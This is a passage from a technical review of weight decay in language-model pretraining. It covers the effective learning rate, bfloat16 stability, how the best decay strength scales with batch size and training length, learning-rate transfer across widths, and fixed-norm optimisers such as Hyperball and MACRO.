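The bound is for linear least squares, so it is only an analogy for language models, but there is direct evidence that noise can hide progress in them too. D'Angelo and colleagues trained models from their runs further at a tiny learning rate, which removes most of the noise. Models trained with weight decay could start this phase with a higher loss than models trained without it and still finish with a lower one. Averaging the weights over recent steps, another way to reduce noise, also removed much of the apparent difference between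 runs with different λ.

Liu and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model with weight decay λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, holding the learning rate constant after warmup and then lowering it over the last 10% or 30% of training. With the 30% phase, the loss with weight decay fell below the loss without it by the end of training. With the 10% phase, it was still higher when training ended. Weight decay can therefore appear to help or hurt depending on the learning-rate schedule, even when the peak rate and training length stay the same.

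This helps explain two results from runs at a constant learning rate. Thomas found that stronger decay raised the loss of his small GPT-2-style model. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues point to a similar experiment in the original AdamW paper, where the best λ was zero at a constant rate but positive with a cosine schedule. When a run at a constant rate has no decay, its growing weights automatically reduce the relative step, which removes some of the noise. Decay holds the relative step steady, so a schedule is needed to lower it.

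If decay helps by keeping the effective rate high early on, keeping the weights small until the end should have no benefit. Liu and colleagues tested this with a run whose weights followed those of a λ = 0.3 run early in training and then grew faster, so the effective rate fell more steeply towards the end. This run reached a lower final loss than ordinary decay at λ = 0.3. The result is consistent with the Muon experiments in the previous section, in which decay during only the first 10% of training beat constant decay.

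Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the loss curve from the learning-rate schedule, with one term for progress and another for accumulated noise. They fitted it to four runs and used it to predict four others, all eight with λ = 0 or λ = 0.1. The typical error was 0.024 with the ordinary learning rate and 0.013 with the effective one. The improvement supports the account, but an error of 0.013 is too large for the formula to predict how much a particular model would gain from decay.

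### Stability in 16-bit precision

The effective learning rate does not account for everything that decay does. D'Angelo and colleagues trained models without decay at the same effective learning rate as their runs with decay. These runs worked in 32-bit precision but diverged in the middle of training in bfloat16.

Training can also diverge under the ordinary learning-rate schedule. In the earlier bfloat16 runs with a peak learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without weight decay diverged despite gradient clipping, a common safeguard that limits the size of the gradient at each step. The runs with weight decay did not diverge.

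D'Angelo and colleagues did not establish why this happens. A loss of precision in the weights themselves is not an obvious explanation, because a floating-point number has about the same relative precision at any size. If weights and updates both grow tenfold, so do the rounding errors, and the relative error stays the same.

A more likely cause is that some later calculations depend on absolute size. Attention, for instance, converts scores into proportions by taking exponentials, so an error of 0.25 in a score changes its exponential by up to 28%. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers are about 0.03 apart between 4 and 8 but 0.5 apart between 64 and 128, so rounding alone can cause an error of 0.25 in the larger scores. GPT-2 computes the scores from the product of two weight matrices, so tripling the size of both can make the scores nine times as large. This explanation is a conjecture, but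 one could test it by repeating the runs with QK-Norm, which GPT-2 doesn't use and which stops the scores from growing with the weights.

If it is right, the danger is smaller in newer models that have QK-Norm, such as Alibaba's Qwen3. The divergence shows that two runs with the same effective learning rate can differ greatly in stability. But the evidence for it comes from one small model with an older design, so it does not show that every model trained in bfloat16 needs decay.

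### Whether decay is dispensable

The matching experiments show that changing the learning rate can give the same benefit as decay, but switching decay off is not enough by itself. A run with λ = 0 and an unchanged schedule usually ends with a higher loss, and raising its peak learning rate helps little. To match a run with decay, it needs a learning rate that keeps climbing as the weights grow. In both experiments, the researchers derived that rate from a run with decay, so they had to train with decay first. The weights also become very large, which is risky in 16-bit precision.

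Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the loss and point out that runs with matching loss curves may still differ in their weights, internal representations and performance on later tasks.

These experiments suggest that developers should choose a schedule for the effective learning rate, then find a stable way to produce it. Weight decay takes little compute and is fairly stable, but it controls the effective rate only indirectly. Optimisers such as Hyperball control it more directly by fixing the norm of the weight matrices.

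## How the best strength depends on model size, data and batch size

If weight decay lowers the loss by keeping the effective learning rate high, its best strength, λ, should depend on the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training. Experiments with language models have found that the best λ rises in proportion to the batch size and falls as training gets longer, so the usual value of 0.1 suits some runs and is several times too high or too low for others. The loss is fairly flat around the best value, but setting λ several times too high or too low can still hide much of the 0.02 to 0.03 reduction in loss that weight decay usually gives.

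### AdamW weights as a running average

Most of this work builds on an observation by Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*. Write $u_t$ for Adam's rescaled gradient at step $t$. The AdamW update is then

$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1} - \eta u_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1} + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{u_t}{\lambda}\right)$$

The right-hand side has the form of an exponential moving average, which keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the old average and adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the newest item. Here $\alpha = \eta\lambda$ and the items are the updates, scaled by $-1/\lambda$. Repeating the step from the initial weights $w_0$ gives

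$$w_T = (1-\eta\lambda)^T w_0 + \eta\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-\eta\lambda)^{T-t}\left(-\frac{u_t}{\lambda}\right)$$

An update $k$ steps old counts for $(1-\eta\lambda)^k \approx e^{-\eta\lambda k}$ as much as the newest one, so the average covers roughly the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this is 10,000 steps. An update from 5,000 steps ago has 61% of its original influence, and one from 30,000 steps ago has 5%.

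Whether 10,000 steps is long or short depends on the run. A run on $D$ tokens with batches of $B$ tokens takes $D/B$ steps, so the average covers a fraction

$$\tau = \frac{1/(\eta\lambda)}{D/B} = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

of it. This is the averaging timescale. For a run of 20,000 steps, the example gives τ = 0.5.

Averaging updates over a longer timescale τ smooths out more of the noise from individual batches, but it also retains more of the updates from early in training, when the model was much worse. An intermediate τ should therefore work best.

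The averaging picture is only approximate because each update depends on the current weights, whereas the inputs to a true average do not depend on the average. Changing λ therefore changes the updates as well. The learning rate also varies during a run, and papers usually calculate τ from the peak learning rate, so τ values are comparable only between runs whose schedules have the same shape.

Wang and Aitchison also prove that in a fully scale-invariant network, the weights of two AdamW runs follow exactly the same path, up to a constant factor, if the runs have the same product ηλ at every step and the same ratio of first step size to initial weight size. The learning rate and λ therefore matter separately only at the start. This agrees with the norm balance in the previous section, where the relative step also depends only on ηλ.

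### Does the best timescale stay constant?

Wang and Aitchison expected the best τ to stay roughly the same as the dataset grows, and so the best λ to fall in inverse proportion to the number of steps. They tested this on image classifiers and on a 124-million-parameter language model trained on a quarter, a half and all of OpenWebText, with λ between 0.004 and 2. The best λ fell as the dataset grew, while the best τ changed much less. They trained each language model once per setting and made about four passes over the data, so the experiment does not test single-pass training.

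Other rules also keep τ constant. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* describes *Complete(d)P*, a recipe for transferring settings between model sizes, as making both η and λ proportional to $\sqrt{B/D}$. Then ηλ is proportional to $B/D$, which is one over the number of steps.

### The Power Lines experiments

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of λ, *Power Lines*. They trained about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, at 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter, on SlimPajama, a cleaned web dataset. All runs were single-pass and used AdamW with a learning rate that fell linearly to zero. At most combinations of model size, training length and batch size, they tried values of λ a factor of two apart. They then fitted a parabola to the loss as a function of log τ and took its lowest point as the best τ.

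The best τ was not constant. It fell as the number of tokens per parameter rose, following

$$\tau_{\text{best}} = 1.084 \times \text{TPP}^{-0.527}$$

with an R² of 0.975, meaning that the formula accounts for almost all the variation between the fitted points. Bergsma and colleagues describe the best τ as falling from around 1 at 1 TPP to 0.01 at 1,000 TPP. The fitted constants give 0.03 at 1,000, and the figure for 1 TPP is an extrapolation, since the shortest runs were at 20. Four runs that they left out of the fit also landed close to the line. One was a 3.3-billion-parameter model at 30 TPP, which took about 1,000 times as much compute as the smallest run in the study.

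At a fixed model size and training length, the best τ stayed the same over a wide range of batch sizes. Since τ is proportional to $B/\lambda$, the best λ must be proportional to the batch size. This relationship held until about the critical batch size, where a run needs twice as many tokens to reach a given loss as it would with small batches. Above that size, the best λ levelled off or fell.

There is much more evidence for small models and short runs. Bergsma and colleagues tuned weight decay (λ) at 1,280 tokens per parameter (TPP) for only one batch size, in the 111-million-parameter model. They tuned it only once for the 3.3-billion-parameter model, at 30 TPP. They also took the learning rate (η) from a small model and did not search over every combination of η and λ, so a better pair may exist.

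### What tuning λ is worth

For the 610-million-parameter model at 20 TPP, Bergsma and colleagues compared the default λ of 0.1 with a tuned λ at eight batch sizes. The second column below gives the best λ according to their formula, calculated from a peak learning rate of about 0.002.

| Batch size (tokens) | Best λ from the formula | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at tuned λ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
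| 0.13 million | 0.02 | 2.595 | 2.579 | 0.016 |
| 0.26 million | 0.05 | 2.570 | 2.565 | 0.005 |
| 0.52 million | 0.09 | 2.563 | 2.563 | 0 |
| 1.0 million | 0.19 | 2.573 | 2.570 | 0.003 |
| 2.1 million | 0.38 | 2.599 | 2.592 | 0.007 |
| 4.1 million | 0.75 | 2.649 | 2.637 | 0.012 |
| 8.3 million | above the critical batch size | 2.755 | 2.733 | 0.022 |
| 16.5 million | above the critical batch size | 2.923 | 2.891 | 0.032 |

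At the batch size with the lowest loss, the default weight decay was almost exactly right, so tuning it gained nothing. A twofold error raised the loss by 0.003 to 0.005, and a fourfold error raised it by 0.007 in one direction and 0.016 in the other. Some of the increase from the twofold error could be chance. When Bergsma and colleagues repeated runs of their smallest model at six different settings, the standard deviation of the loss was always below 0.003.

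The largest gain, 0.032, is as big as the usual benefit of using weight decay at all. But it occurs at a batch size that raises the loss by more than 0.3 even with the best λ, so few developers would choose that batch size unless they needed to finish training in very few steps.

Tuning the learning rate with λ fixed at 0.1 did worse than tuning λ at six of the eight batch sizes, tied at one and did better at one. Both methods change the product ηλ, but a higher learning rate also makes the first steps larger relative to the initial weights. Above a certain learning rate, training became unstable and did not recover, so raising λ is a safer way to increase the product.

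### A worked example

Putting the fitted timescale into the definition of τ gives a formula for the best λ:

$$\lambda_{\text{best}} = \frac{B}{\eta D\,\tau_{\text{best}}} = \frac{B \times \text{TPP}^{0.527}}{1.084\,\eta D}$$

Take a model with one billion parameters, batches of one million tokens and a peak learning rate of 0.001.

| TPP | Training steps | Best τ | Best λ | Steps averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
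| 20 | 20,000 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 4,500 |
| 200 | 200,000 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 13,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 28,000 |

As training gets longer, the averaging should cover more steps but a smaller fraction of the run. Between 20 and 200 TPP, λ falls threefold under the formula, whereas it would fall tenfold if τ were kept constant, as Wang and Aitchison suggested.

The best λ also depends on the learning rate. At η = 0.0004, every value in the table is 2.5 times as large, so the best λ at 20 TPP becomes 0.56. A recommended λ therefore means little without its learning rate and batch size.

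### Other sweeps

Han and colleagues varied λ in two families of language models, keeping the other settings the same within each sweep. At 20 TPP, the lowest pretraining loss came at λ = 0.5 for Llama-2 models with 0.5 billion and one billion parameters, 0.6 for a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, and 1.0 for a Llama-2 model with four billion. These are five to ten times the default. At 140 TPP, the same OLMo-2 model did better at 0.1 than at 0.3 or 1.0. (The best λ for performance after fine-tuning is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

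The best λ falls with longer training, as in Power Lines, though perhaps more steeply than its formula predicts. If only the training length changed, the formula would lower the best λ from 0.6 to about 0.24, closer to 0.3 than to 0.1. The sweep included too few values at 140 TPP to locate the optimum precisely.

Han and colleagues also found that weight decay values below 0.1 had little effect on the loss in the smaller Llama-2 models. Values between 0.1 and 3 could raise or lower it, and a value of 10 did serious damage.

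Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tested how Muon's settings should change with batch size. They tuned every setting for batches of 128,000 tokens, then tried 216 rules for adjusting the settings to four larger batch sizes, up to two million tokens. Each run used 1.7 billion tokens. The best rule kept the learning rate for the weight matrices fixed and raised their λ in proportion to the batch size, as Power Lines recommends for AdamW. Two rules that they derived from theory kept λ fixed and raised the learning rate. At batch sizes of one million tokens or more, both did worse than leaving all the settings unchanged.

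The same rule failed when Dang and colleagues trained an image classifier in a single pass over CIFAR-5M. Scaling λ with the batch size did no better than leaving all the settings unchanged, while raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size worked well. So the proportional rule is well supported for language models, under two optimisers, but single-pass training alone doesn't guarantee that it will work.

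### Why learning rates transfer to wider models only with the right decay

Developers often tune the learning rate on a narrow model and carry it over to a wide one. The best-known method, the maximal update parametrisation (µP), divides the learning rate of the main weight matrices by the factor of increase in width. Several groups found that this works well for AdamW only if λ rises by the same factor, so that ηλ stays constant. Kosson and colleagues confirmed this in language models with up to one billion parameters and explained why.

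Consider a layer that turns inputs $X$ into outputs $Y = WX$. A weight update $\Delta W$ changes the outputs by $\Delta Y = \Delta W X$, and the relative sizes satisfy

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta Y\rVert}{\lVert Y\rVert} = r\,\frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}$$

The last fraction is the relative step. The alignment ratio $r$ measures how strongly the update acts on the inputs compared with how strongly the weights do. The aim is to keep the left-hand side the same at every width so that the learning rate transfers.

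At the start of training, the weights are random and unrelated to the inputs, but each update is computed from the inputs and so aligns with them. Under µP's assumptions, this makes $r$ grow with the square root of the width. Wider layers therefore need smaller relative updates, so µP lowers their learning rate.

Kosson and colleagues measured $r$ during training and found that it soon drops to about 1, regardless of width. They show that this can happen when the batch is large relative to the width, as it usually is in practice. From then on, the relative step must be the same for wide and narrow layers. Since the relative step settles at a value proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, the product $\eta\lambda$ must also stay the same across widths.

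For example, suppose a model becomes 16 times as wide and µP divides η by 16. If λ stays fixed, the relative step settles at a quarter of its original size, and the wide model learns too slowly at a learning rate that suited the narrow one. If λ also becomes 16 times as large, the relative step settles at its original size. The lower learning rate then matters mainly before the weights reach their balance, when it acts like a longer warmup. Kosson and colleagues found that a stronger explicit warmup could largely replace µP's scaling.

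Learning rates transfer across widths better without weight decay than with a fixed λ, but less well than with a constant ηλ. Without decay, the relative step eventually stops depending on the peak learning rate (see the previous section), so it also ends up similar at every width.

Wang and Aitchison reached the same rule from the averaging timescale. They trained eight-layer language models with widths from 256 to 1,024, dividing the learning rate by the width, and found that the best λ rose roughly in proportion to the width. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) instead recommends raising λ with the square root of the width, to keep each layer's amplification of its input constant. For a model four times as wide, the first rule multiplies λ by four and the second by two. A twofold difference in λ changed the loss by at most 0.005 in the Power Lines table,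 so telling the rules apart would take many runs or a very large change in width.

### A rule that wins at small scale and loses at large scale

Keeping ηλ constant is right when only the width changes, but Xiao found that it fails when the training length changes too. He trained six-layer models of increasing width at 20 TPP, so the wider models also trained for longer, and compared two ways of setting the decay. One used µP and removed the same fraction of each weight per step, 0.000566, at every width. The other made both the learning rate and the fraction removed per step inversely proportional to the width. Because the two methods also set learning rates differently, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decay.

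The constant decay gave a lower loss in small models and a higher loss in large ones. Xiao calls such a reversal a "scaling law crossover". He attributes it to the number of training steps. µP assumes this number is fixed, but it grows roughly with the square of the width at constant TPP. The constant decay also kept the weights of the large models very small throughout training.

The averaging timescale makes this explanation more precise. The table assumes batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, which Xiao used in a related experiment.

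| Width | Training steps | τ, constant decay | τ, decay shrinking with width | Best τ from Power Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5,400 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 4,096 | 204,000 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

At a width of 512, constant decay is closer than the other method to the best τ, which is unsurprising because Xiao tuned it at that width. At a width of 4,096, constant decay averages over less than 1% of the run, about 25 times too little, while the other method is off by a factor of two.

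The winning method would probably also fail at a larger scale, because its timescale is inversely proportional to the width. At a width of 20,000, the timescale would be about ten times too short unless the batch size also grew.

### What a badly set λ does to an on/off comparison

Most of the comparisons between training with and without decay tried only one or two positive values of λ. If those values are far from the best one, the comparison understates the benefit of decay or shows none. For Han and colleagues' smaller Llama-2 models, for example, comparing λ = 0.01 with λ = 0.05 would have suggested that decay hardly matters, although the lowest loss came at 0.5.

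The Power Lines formula gives a rough check on whether the earlier comparisons used suitable values of λ. For D'Angelo and colleagues' first set of runs, it predicts a best λ of about 0.17. They tried 0.1 and 0.3, which are on either side of that value, so their comparison was a fair test of weight decay.

Ni and colleagues found no benefit from weight decay in a one-billion-parameter model at 96 tokens per parameter, but their λ may have been too small. If they used a learning rate near 0.0001 and batches of half a million to a million tokens, the best λ would have been about 0.5 to 1. The usual 0.1 would then have been five to ten times too weak to show much effect. This is a guess because their λ is unknown, but it fits the earlier explanation based on slow weight growth.

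The formula fails for Thomas's small model. It gives about 0.34, which matches the highest value he tried, the one that produced his worst loss. He kept the learning rate constant, whereas Bergsma and colleagues always lowered it to zero. Their formula evidently doesn't work for his schedule.

An untuned λ can also distort comparisons between two kinds of decay. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, compared a constant λ of 0.1 with a λ that falls along with the learning rate. The experiments used mixture-of-experts models trained with Muon at 600 to 650 tokens per active parameter (counting only the parameters that process a given token). In the largest model, with 932 million parameters, the falling λ reached a loss of 2.630, compared with 2.675 for the constant λ, and matched the constant run's best loss in about 30% fewer steps.

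A gain of 0.045 is large, but Apte did not try other values of λ. His constant setting corresponds to τ = 0.006, while the Power Lines formula gives 0.036 for that ratio of tokens to active parameters. By that estimate, his baseline's decay was about six times too strong, though the formula was fitted to AdamW and ordinary dense models, so it is only a rough guide here. The falling version applies roughly a quarter less decay in total, so some of its advantage may simply come from weaker decay. Rerunning the baseline at λ = 0.02 would help settle the question.

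Xiao warns that poor tuning can lead researchers to reject good ideas, or to accept bad ones because the baseline was weak. In weight decay experiments, testing only one λ tends to understate the benefit of decay, while leaving the learning rate untuned in the run without decay tends to overstate it. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate in both runs, and also λ in the run with decay.

### Whether the best λ approaches zero

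In the Power Lines formula, the best λ is proportional to $D^{-0.47}$ when model size, batch size and learning rate are fixed. Training on ten times as much text divides the best λ by about three, so it approaches zero slowly as the amount of text grows.

Very long runs still need weight decay. As training gets longer, the number of steps grows faster than the best λ falls, so the total decay over the run, $1/\tau$ (ηλ times the number of steps), goes up. In the worked example, it rises from 4.5 at 20 TPP to 15 at 200 and 35 at 1,000. The best τ therefore gets smaller with longer training, whereas setting λ to zero would make τ infinite.

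In practice, developers may not need to lower λ much for longer runs, because they tend to use larger batches for those runs. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best batch size grows roughly as $D^{0.38}$. If a developer follows that rule, the best λ is proportional to $D^{-0.09}$, so training on ten times as much text lowers it by only about a fifth. This may be one reason a single default such as 0.1 has worked fairly well over a wide range of training lengths.

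Bergsma and colleagues changed λ by factors of two, so they did not compare the best value with zero. In Semenov and colleagues' experiments, runs without decay fell further behind as training got longer, which agrees with the rising total, but the longest runs stopped at 135 tokens per parameter. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter. At that length, the case against setting λ to zero still depends on extrapolating from shorter runs.

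## Optimisers that fix the size of the weights instead

If weight decay helps by keeping the weights small, and so the effective learning rate high, an optimiser that sets the size of the weights directly should do at least as well. Several groups have built such optimisers. In most comparisons that keep the rest of the optimiser the same, these optimisers reach a final loss roughly 0.005 to 0.015 lower than weight decay does, though careful tuning of weight decay can remove much of the difference.

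### Hyperball, step by step

Hyperball, which Wen and colleagues introduced in June 2026, is a wrapper around an existing optimiser such as Adam or Muon. It records the starting size of each weight matrix, $R = \lVert W_0\rVert$, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries (the Frobenius norm). Each training step then has three parts:

1. Divide the base optimiser's update $u_t$ by its own norm, which leaves only its direction, $\hat u_t = u_t/\lVert u_t\rVert$.
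2. Take a step of length $\eta_t R$ in the opposite direction, giving $\tilde W = W_t - \eta_t R\,\hat u_t$.
3. Rescale the result to the starting norm, $W_{t+1} = R\,\tilde W/\lVert \tilde W\rVert$.

For example, suppose a matrix has two weights, 3 and 4, so that $R = 5$. Let $\eta = 0.1$, and let the update point along $(0.8, -0.6)$, at right angles to the weights. The optimiser subtracts a step of length $\eta R = 0.5$, whatever the size of the update, which gives $(2.6, 4.3)$, with norm about 5.025. Rescaling to norm 5 gives about $(2.59, 4.28)$. The weights have turned by about 0.1 radians, which is the learning rate.

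Wen and colleagues fix the size of only the matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers. They train the embeddings, the normalisation gains and other single-number parameters with ordinary Adam, because their size can carry information the model needs.

Fixing the size of the other matrices need not limit what the model can compute. If a matrix follows a normalisation layer with adjustable gains, doubling the gains has the same effect as doubling the matrix, so the gains can compensate for the fixed size. An, Li and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, where models with a larger fixed norm learned smaller gains. In a 600-million-parameter model, perplexity stayed between 15.296 and 15.329 across a fivefold range of fixed norms.

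### What happens to weight decay on a sphere

Adding weight decay to Hyperball does almost nothing. The matrix before rescaling would be

$$(1-\eta\lambda)W - \eta R\,\hat u = (1-\eta\lambda)\left[W - \frac{\eta}{1-\eta\lambda}R\,\hat u\right]$$

and rescaling removes the factor in front. All that remains is a slightly higher learning rate. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, it rises from 0.01 to 0.01001. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) states a similar result as a theorem, that decay has no first-order effect on a matrix with a fixed Frobenius norm. An and colleagues checked this in a 330-million-parameter model with four fixed-norm optimisers and three learning rates. Switching λ from 0 to 0.1 never changed the validation loss by more than 0.001.

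But *HyperTransfer* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rescaling is a form of weight decay. A step at right angles to the weights increases their norm from $R$ to $R\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so the rescaling shrinks them by a fraction of about $\eta^2/2$. That equals ordinary decay with $\lambda = \eta/2$. In effect, Hyperball sets λ at every step to exactly the value that cancels the growth.

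### Hyperball's results

Wen and colleagues call the Hyperball versions of Adam and Muon AdamH and MuonH. In their main comparison, they trained models with 1.2 billion parameters at 20 to 160 TPP. They fitted a curve to AdamW's losses to estimate how many tokens it would need to match the other optimisers. AdamW would need 20 to 30% more tokens than MuonH to reach the same loss, but only about 10% more than Muon with weight decay. Muon with weight decay would therefore need roughly 9 to 18% more tokens than MuonH, which is the part of the saving due to Hyperball. MuonH's advantage over AdamW grew with training length.

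The largest comparison is between two models with eight billion parameters, each trained on 159 billion tokens (20 TPP). MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW. Wen and colleagues chose the settings of both runs by hand. The runs also differ in the base optimiser as well as in how they control weight size, so it is unclear how much of the 0.04 is due to Hyperball.

Wen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison across training lengths, using 130-million-parameter models. They trained the models with MuonH and with Muon plus weight decay on 1 to 128 billion tokens (about 8 to 1,000 TPP), sweeping the learning rate at each length. MuonH's best loss was lower at every length, and curves fitted to the results level off at 3.065 for MuonH and 3.079 for Muon with decay. Sweeping the learning rate also varied the product ηλ, so the baseline could partly adapt to longer runs, but sweeping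 η and λ jointly might have narrowed the gap.

Hyperball also makes the learning rate easier to carry over from one model size to another. In models with 4 to 512 layers, each trained on 10 billion tokens, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 for AdamH and MuonH, compared with about 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with decay. Across widths from 128 to 2,048, the best learning rate for Hyperball also varied by a factor of 1.4. The learning rates in these sweeps were a factor of $\sqrt2$ apart, so a factor of 1.4 is only one grid step.

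The results are less favourable to Hyperball on a public benchmark, where it helped Adam much more than it helped Muon. The benchmark fixes the data and a small GPT-style model, and counts the steps needed to reach a validation loss of about 3.28. AdamH took 4,875 steps and AdamW took 5,625. MuonH and Muon with tuned decay both took 3,325, and a variant called NorMuon took 3,250 with either Hyperball or tuned decay. For Muon and NorMuon, the final loss was only about 0.001 lower with Hyperball than with tuned decay.

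### Converting one kind of run into the other

Hyperball runs usually have a higher loss than decay runs early on and overtake them as the learning rate falls. Runs with decay overtake runs without it in the same way, which suggests that the effective learning rate is again responsible.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026; not the Xiao who compared an L2 penalty with weight decay) tested this directly in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*. They recorded how fast the weights turned in a MuonH run, then adjusted the learning rate of Muon with decay at every step to turn its weights equally fast. They also did the reverse. In both cases, the adjusted run's validation loss largely followed that of the run it copied. They conclude that Hyperball acts mainly as a hidden learning-rate schedule and does not find better update directions.

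Yuan and colleagues showed how to do the conversion without first running the optimiser to be copied. To imitate Muon, a Hyperball run keeps track of $s_t$, the norm that Muon's weights would have had by that step. It then sets its own learning rate to

$$\eta^H_t = \frac{\eta_t\,\lVert u_t\rVert}{(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,s_t}$$

and rescales its gradients by $R/s_t$, so that the momentum also matches. In a fully scale-invariant network, they prove that the two runs then compute the same function at every step. Their experiments used a 124-million-parameter model and 3 billion tokens, with one seed. In a scale-invariant version of the model, Muon finished at 3.213 and MuonH at 3.210, and each converted run matched its target to within about 0.0001.

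Ordinary language models are only partly scale invariant, so for them Yuan and colleagues had the imitating run calculate its gradients as if its weights had the same norm as the target run's. This makes the close match less informative, because Muon imitating MuonH is then almost the same algorithm as MuonH, with the changing norm kept only as a record. Xiao and colleagues' test is less precise but changes only the learning rate.

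### Equal schedules that are not equal

The conversion also revealed a problem with comparing the two kinds of optimiser under the same schedule. Yuan and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 10% of its peak in both. The effective rate of MuonH also fell to 10%, because its weights have a fixed size. That of Muon with decay fell to 4.7% on average, which implies that its weights roughly doubled in size after the effective rate peaked. (If its weights had had time to settle at each new learning rate, the effective rate would have fallen only to $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 32%.)

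The table gives the final validation losses, with the peak learning rates tuned separately for each optimiser.

| Final learning rate, as a share of the peak | Muon with decay | MuonH |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for both | 3.238 | 3.238 |
| 10% for Muon, 4.7% for MuonH | 3.238 | 3.221 |
| Zero for both | 3.217 | 3.212 |

Muon and MuonH tie under the same nominal schedule. When their effective learning rates end at the same fraction of the peak, MuonH leads by 0.017. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a mismatch at the end of the schedule does not explain MuonH's advantage. But when they converted that MuonH run back to Muon, Muon also reached 3.221. The better result seems to come from how the effective learning rate changes between its peak and its end.

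The last row is the most useful for a developer, since both optimisers do best when the rate falls to zero. MuonH leads by only 0.005 in that row. Yuan and colleagues kept Muon's λ at 0.1 throughout, so tuning it might have reduced the lead further.

Hyperball does not remove the need to tune a schedule. Xiao and colleagues tried lowering MuonH's learning rate much faster, for example as

$$\eta_t = \eta_0\left[1-(t/T)^{0.4}\right]$$

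which cuts it to about a quarter of its peak halfway through training. This reached the public benchmark's target in 3,150 steps. In other runs, however, aggressive schedules gave MuonH an early lead but left it behind Muon with decay by the end.

### Jointly tuned weight decay

An and colleagues provide the best test of whether fixed-norm optimisers beat well-tuned decay. They compared Muon with MuonH and with their own optimiser, MACRO, which also removes the part of each update that would change the norm before applying Muon's adjustment. One version of MACRO fixes the Frobenius norm. The other fixes the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. They trained each model at 40 TPP, with five seeds. The validation perplexities were:

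| Optimiser | 240 million | 600 million | 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 20.72 | 15.37 | 12.99 |
| MuonH | 20.55 | 15.23 | 12.92 |
| MACRO, Frobenius norm | 20.58 | 15.29 | 12.85 |
| MACRO, spectral norm | 20.50 | 15.30 | 12.90 |

The fixed-norm optimisers reached a lower loss at every size, by 0.005 to 0.011. These differences are small but probably not due to chance, since perplexity varied by only about 0.01 between seeds, which is less than 0.001 in loss.

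An and colleagues then tuned Muon's learning rate and λ together in the 240-million-parameter model, trying twelve combinations. The best, with a learning rate of 0.032 and λ = 0.05, reached a perplexity of 20.583. MACRO with a fixed Frobenius norm reached 20.579 without any decay, so tuning almost closed the gap. The spectral version of MACRO reached 20.502, which is still about 0.004 lower in loss than tuned Muon. Muon's worst combination gave 23.345, which is 0.13 higher in loss than its best. A developer who can't run such a sweep therefore has more to gain from a fixed-norm optimiser than the comparison with tuned Muon suggests.

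Fixed-norm optimisers also depend less on warmup, the gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training. With weight decay, the weights take many steps to settle at a stable size, whereas a fixed norm sets the relative step from the beginning. In the 240-million-parameter model, removing a 5% warmup raised Muon's perplexity from 20.650 to 20.868, but slightly lowered the perplexity of MACRO with the Frobenius norm, from 20.560 to 20.543.

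In another experiment, An and colleagues removed the usual normalisation layers with adjustable gains from a 330-million-parameter model. The best loss was 2.813 with Muon and 2.739 with spectral MACRO, and Muon diverged at the highest learning rate. Muon's best run used no weight decay (λ = 0), so the result shows only that fixing the norm beats letting the weights grow unchecked in such a network, not that it beats weight decay.

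### Decay that disappears in rounding

Muon and MACRO differed most when the weights were stored in bfloat16. Compared with 32-bit storage, bfloat16 raised Muon's validation loss by 1.15 in the 240-million-parameter model and 0.94 in the 600-million-parameter one. With MACRO and a fixed Frobenius norm, the loss rose by only 0.017 and 0.024.

An and colleagues attribute this to rounding. A bfloat16 number has so few digits that a change of less than about 0.2 to 0.4% has no effect. Weight decay usually removes much less than that per step, so rounding cancels it and the weights grow as if λ were zero. Once the weights are large enough, rounding also cancels many of Muon's updates. Under a fixed Frobenius norm, the size of each update relative to the weights equals the learning rate, so rounding starts to cancel many updates only when the rate falls to about 0.002, late in training.

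This is hard to reconcile with D'Angelo and colleagues' bfloat16 runs, in which decay of at most 0.03% per step prevented divergence. Perhaps their software kept a more precise copy of the weights or combined decay with the update before rounding. Many training systems keep a 32-bit copy for this reason, and decay then works normally.

### Normalising the whole network

Unlike Hyperball, *nGPT* (2024) also changes the architecture. It scales every vector in the embeddings and weight matrices to length one, along with the hidden states that pass between layers, and says that this makes weight decay unnecessary. It reports reaching the same accuracy in 4 to 20 times fewer steps. This speedup is far larger than any fixed-norm optimiser has achieved over weight decay, but *nGPT* also adds learned step sizes for each layer's contribution, so the speedup can't be credited to fixed weight norms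 alone.

*Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) extends the design to mixture-of-experts models that combine attention and Mamba-2 layers. The new training recipe includes a logarithmic learning-rate schedule and a cap on how far each step can turn the weights, so here too the speed of turning must still be controlled when the norm is fixed.

### Cautious weight decay

The cautious weight decay of Chen and colleagues, described in the section on theory, decays a weight only when the optimiser's update is also moving it towards zero:

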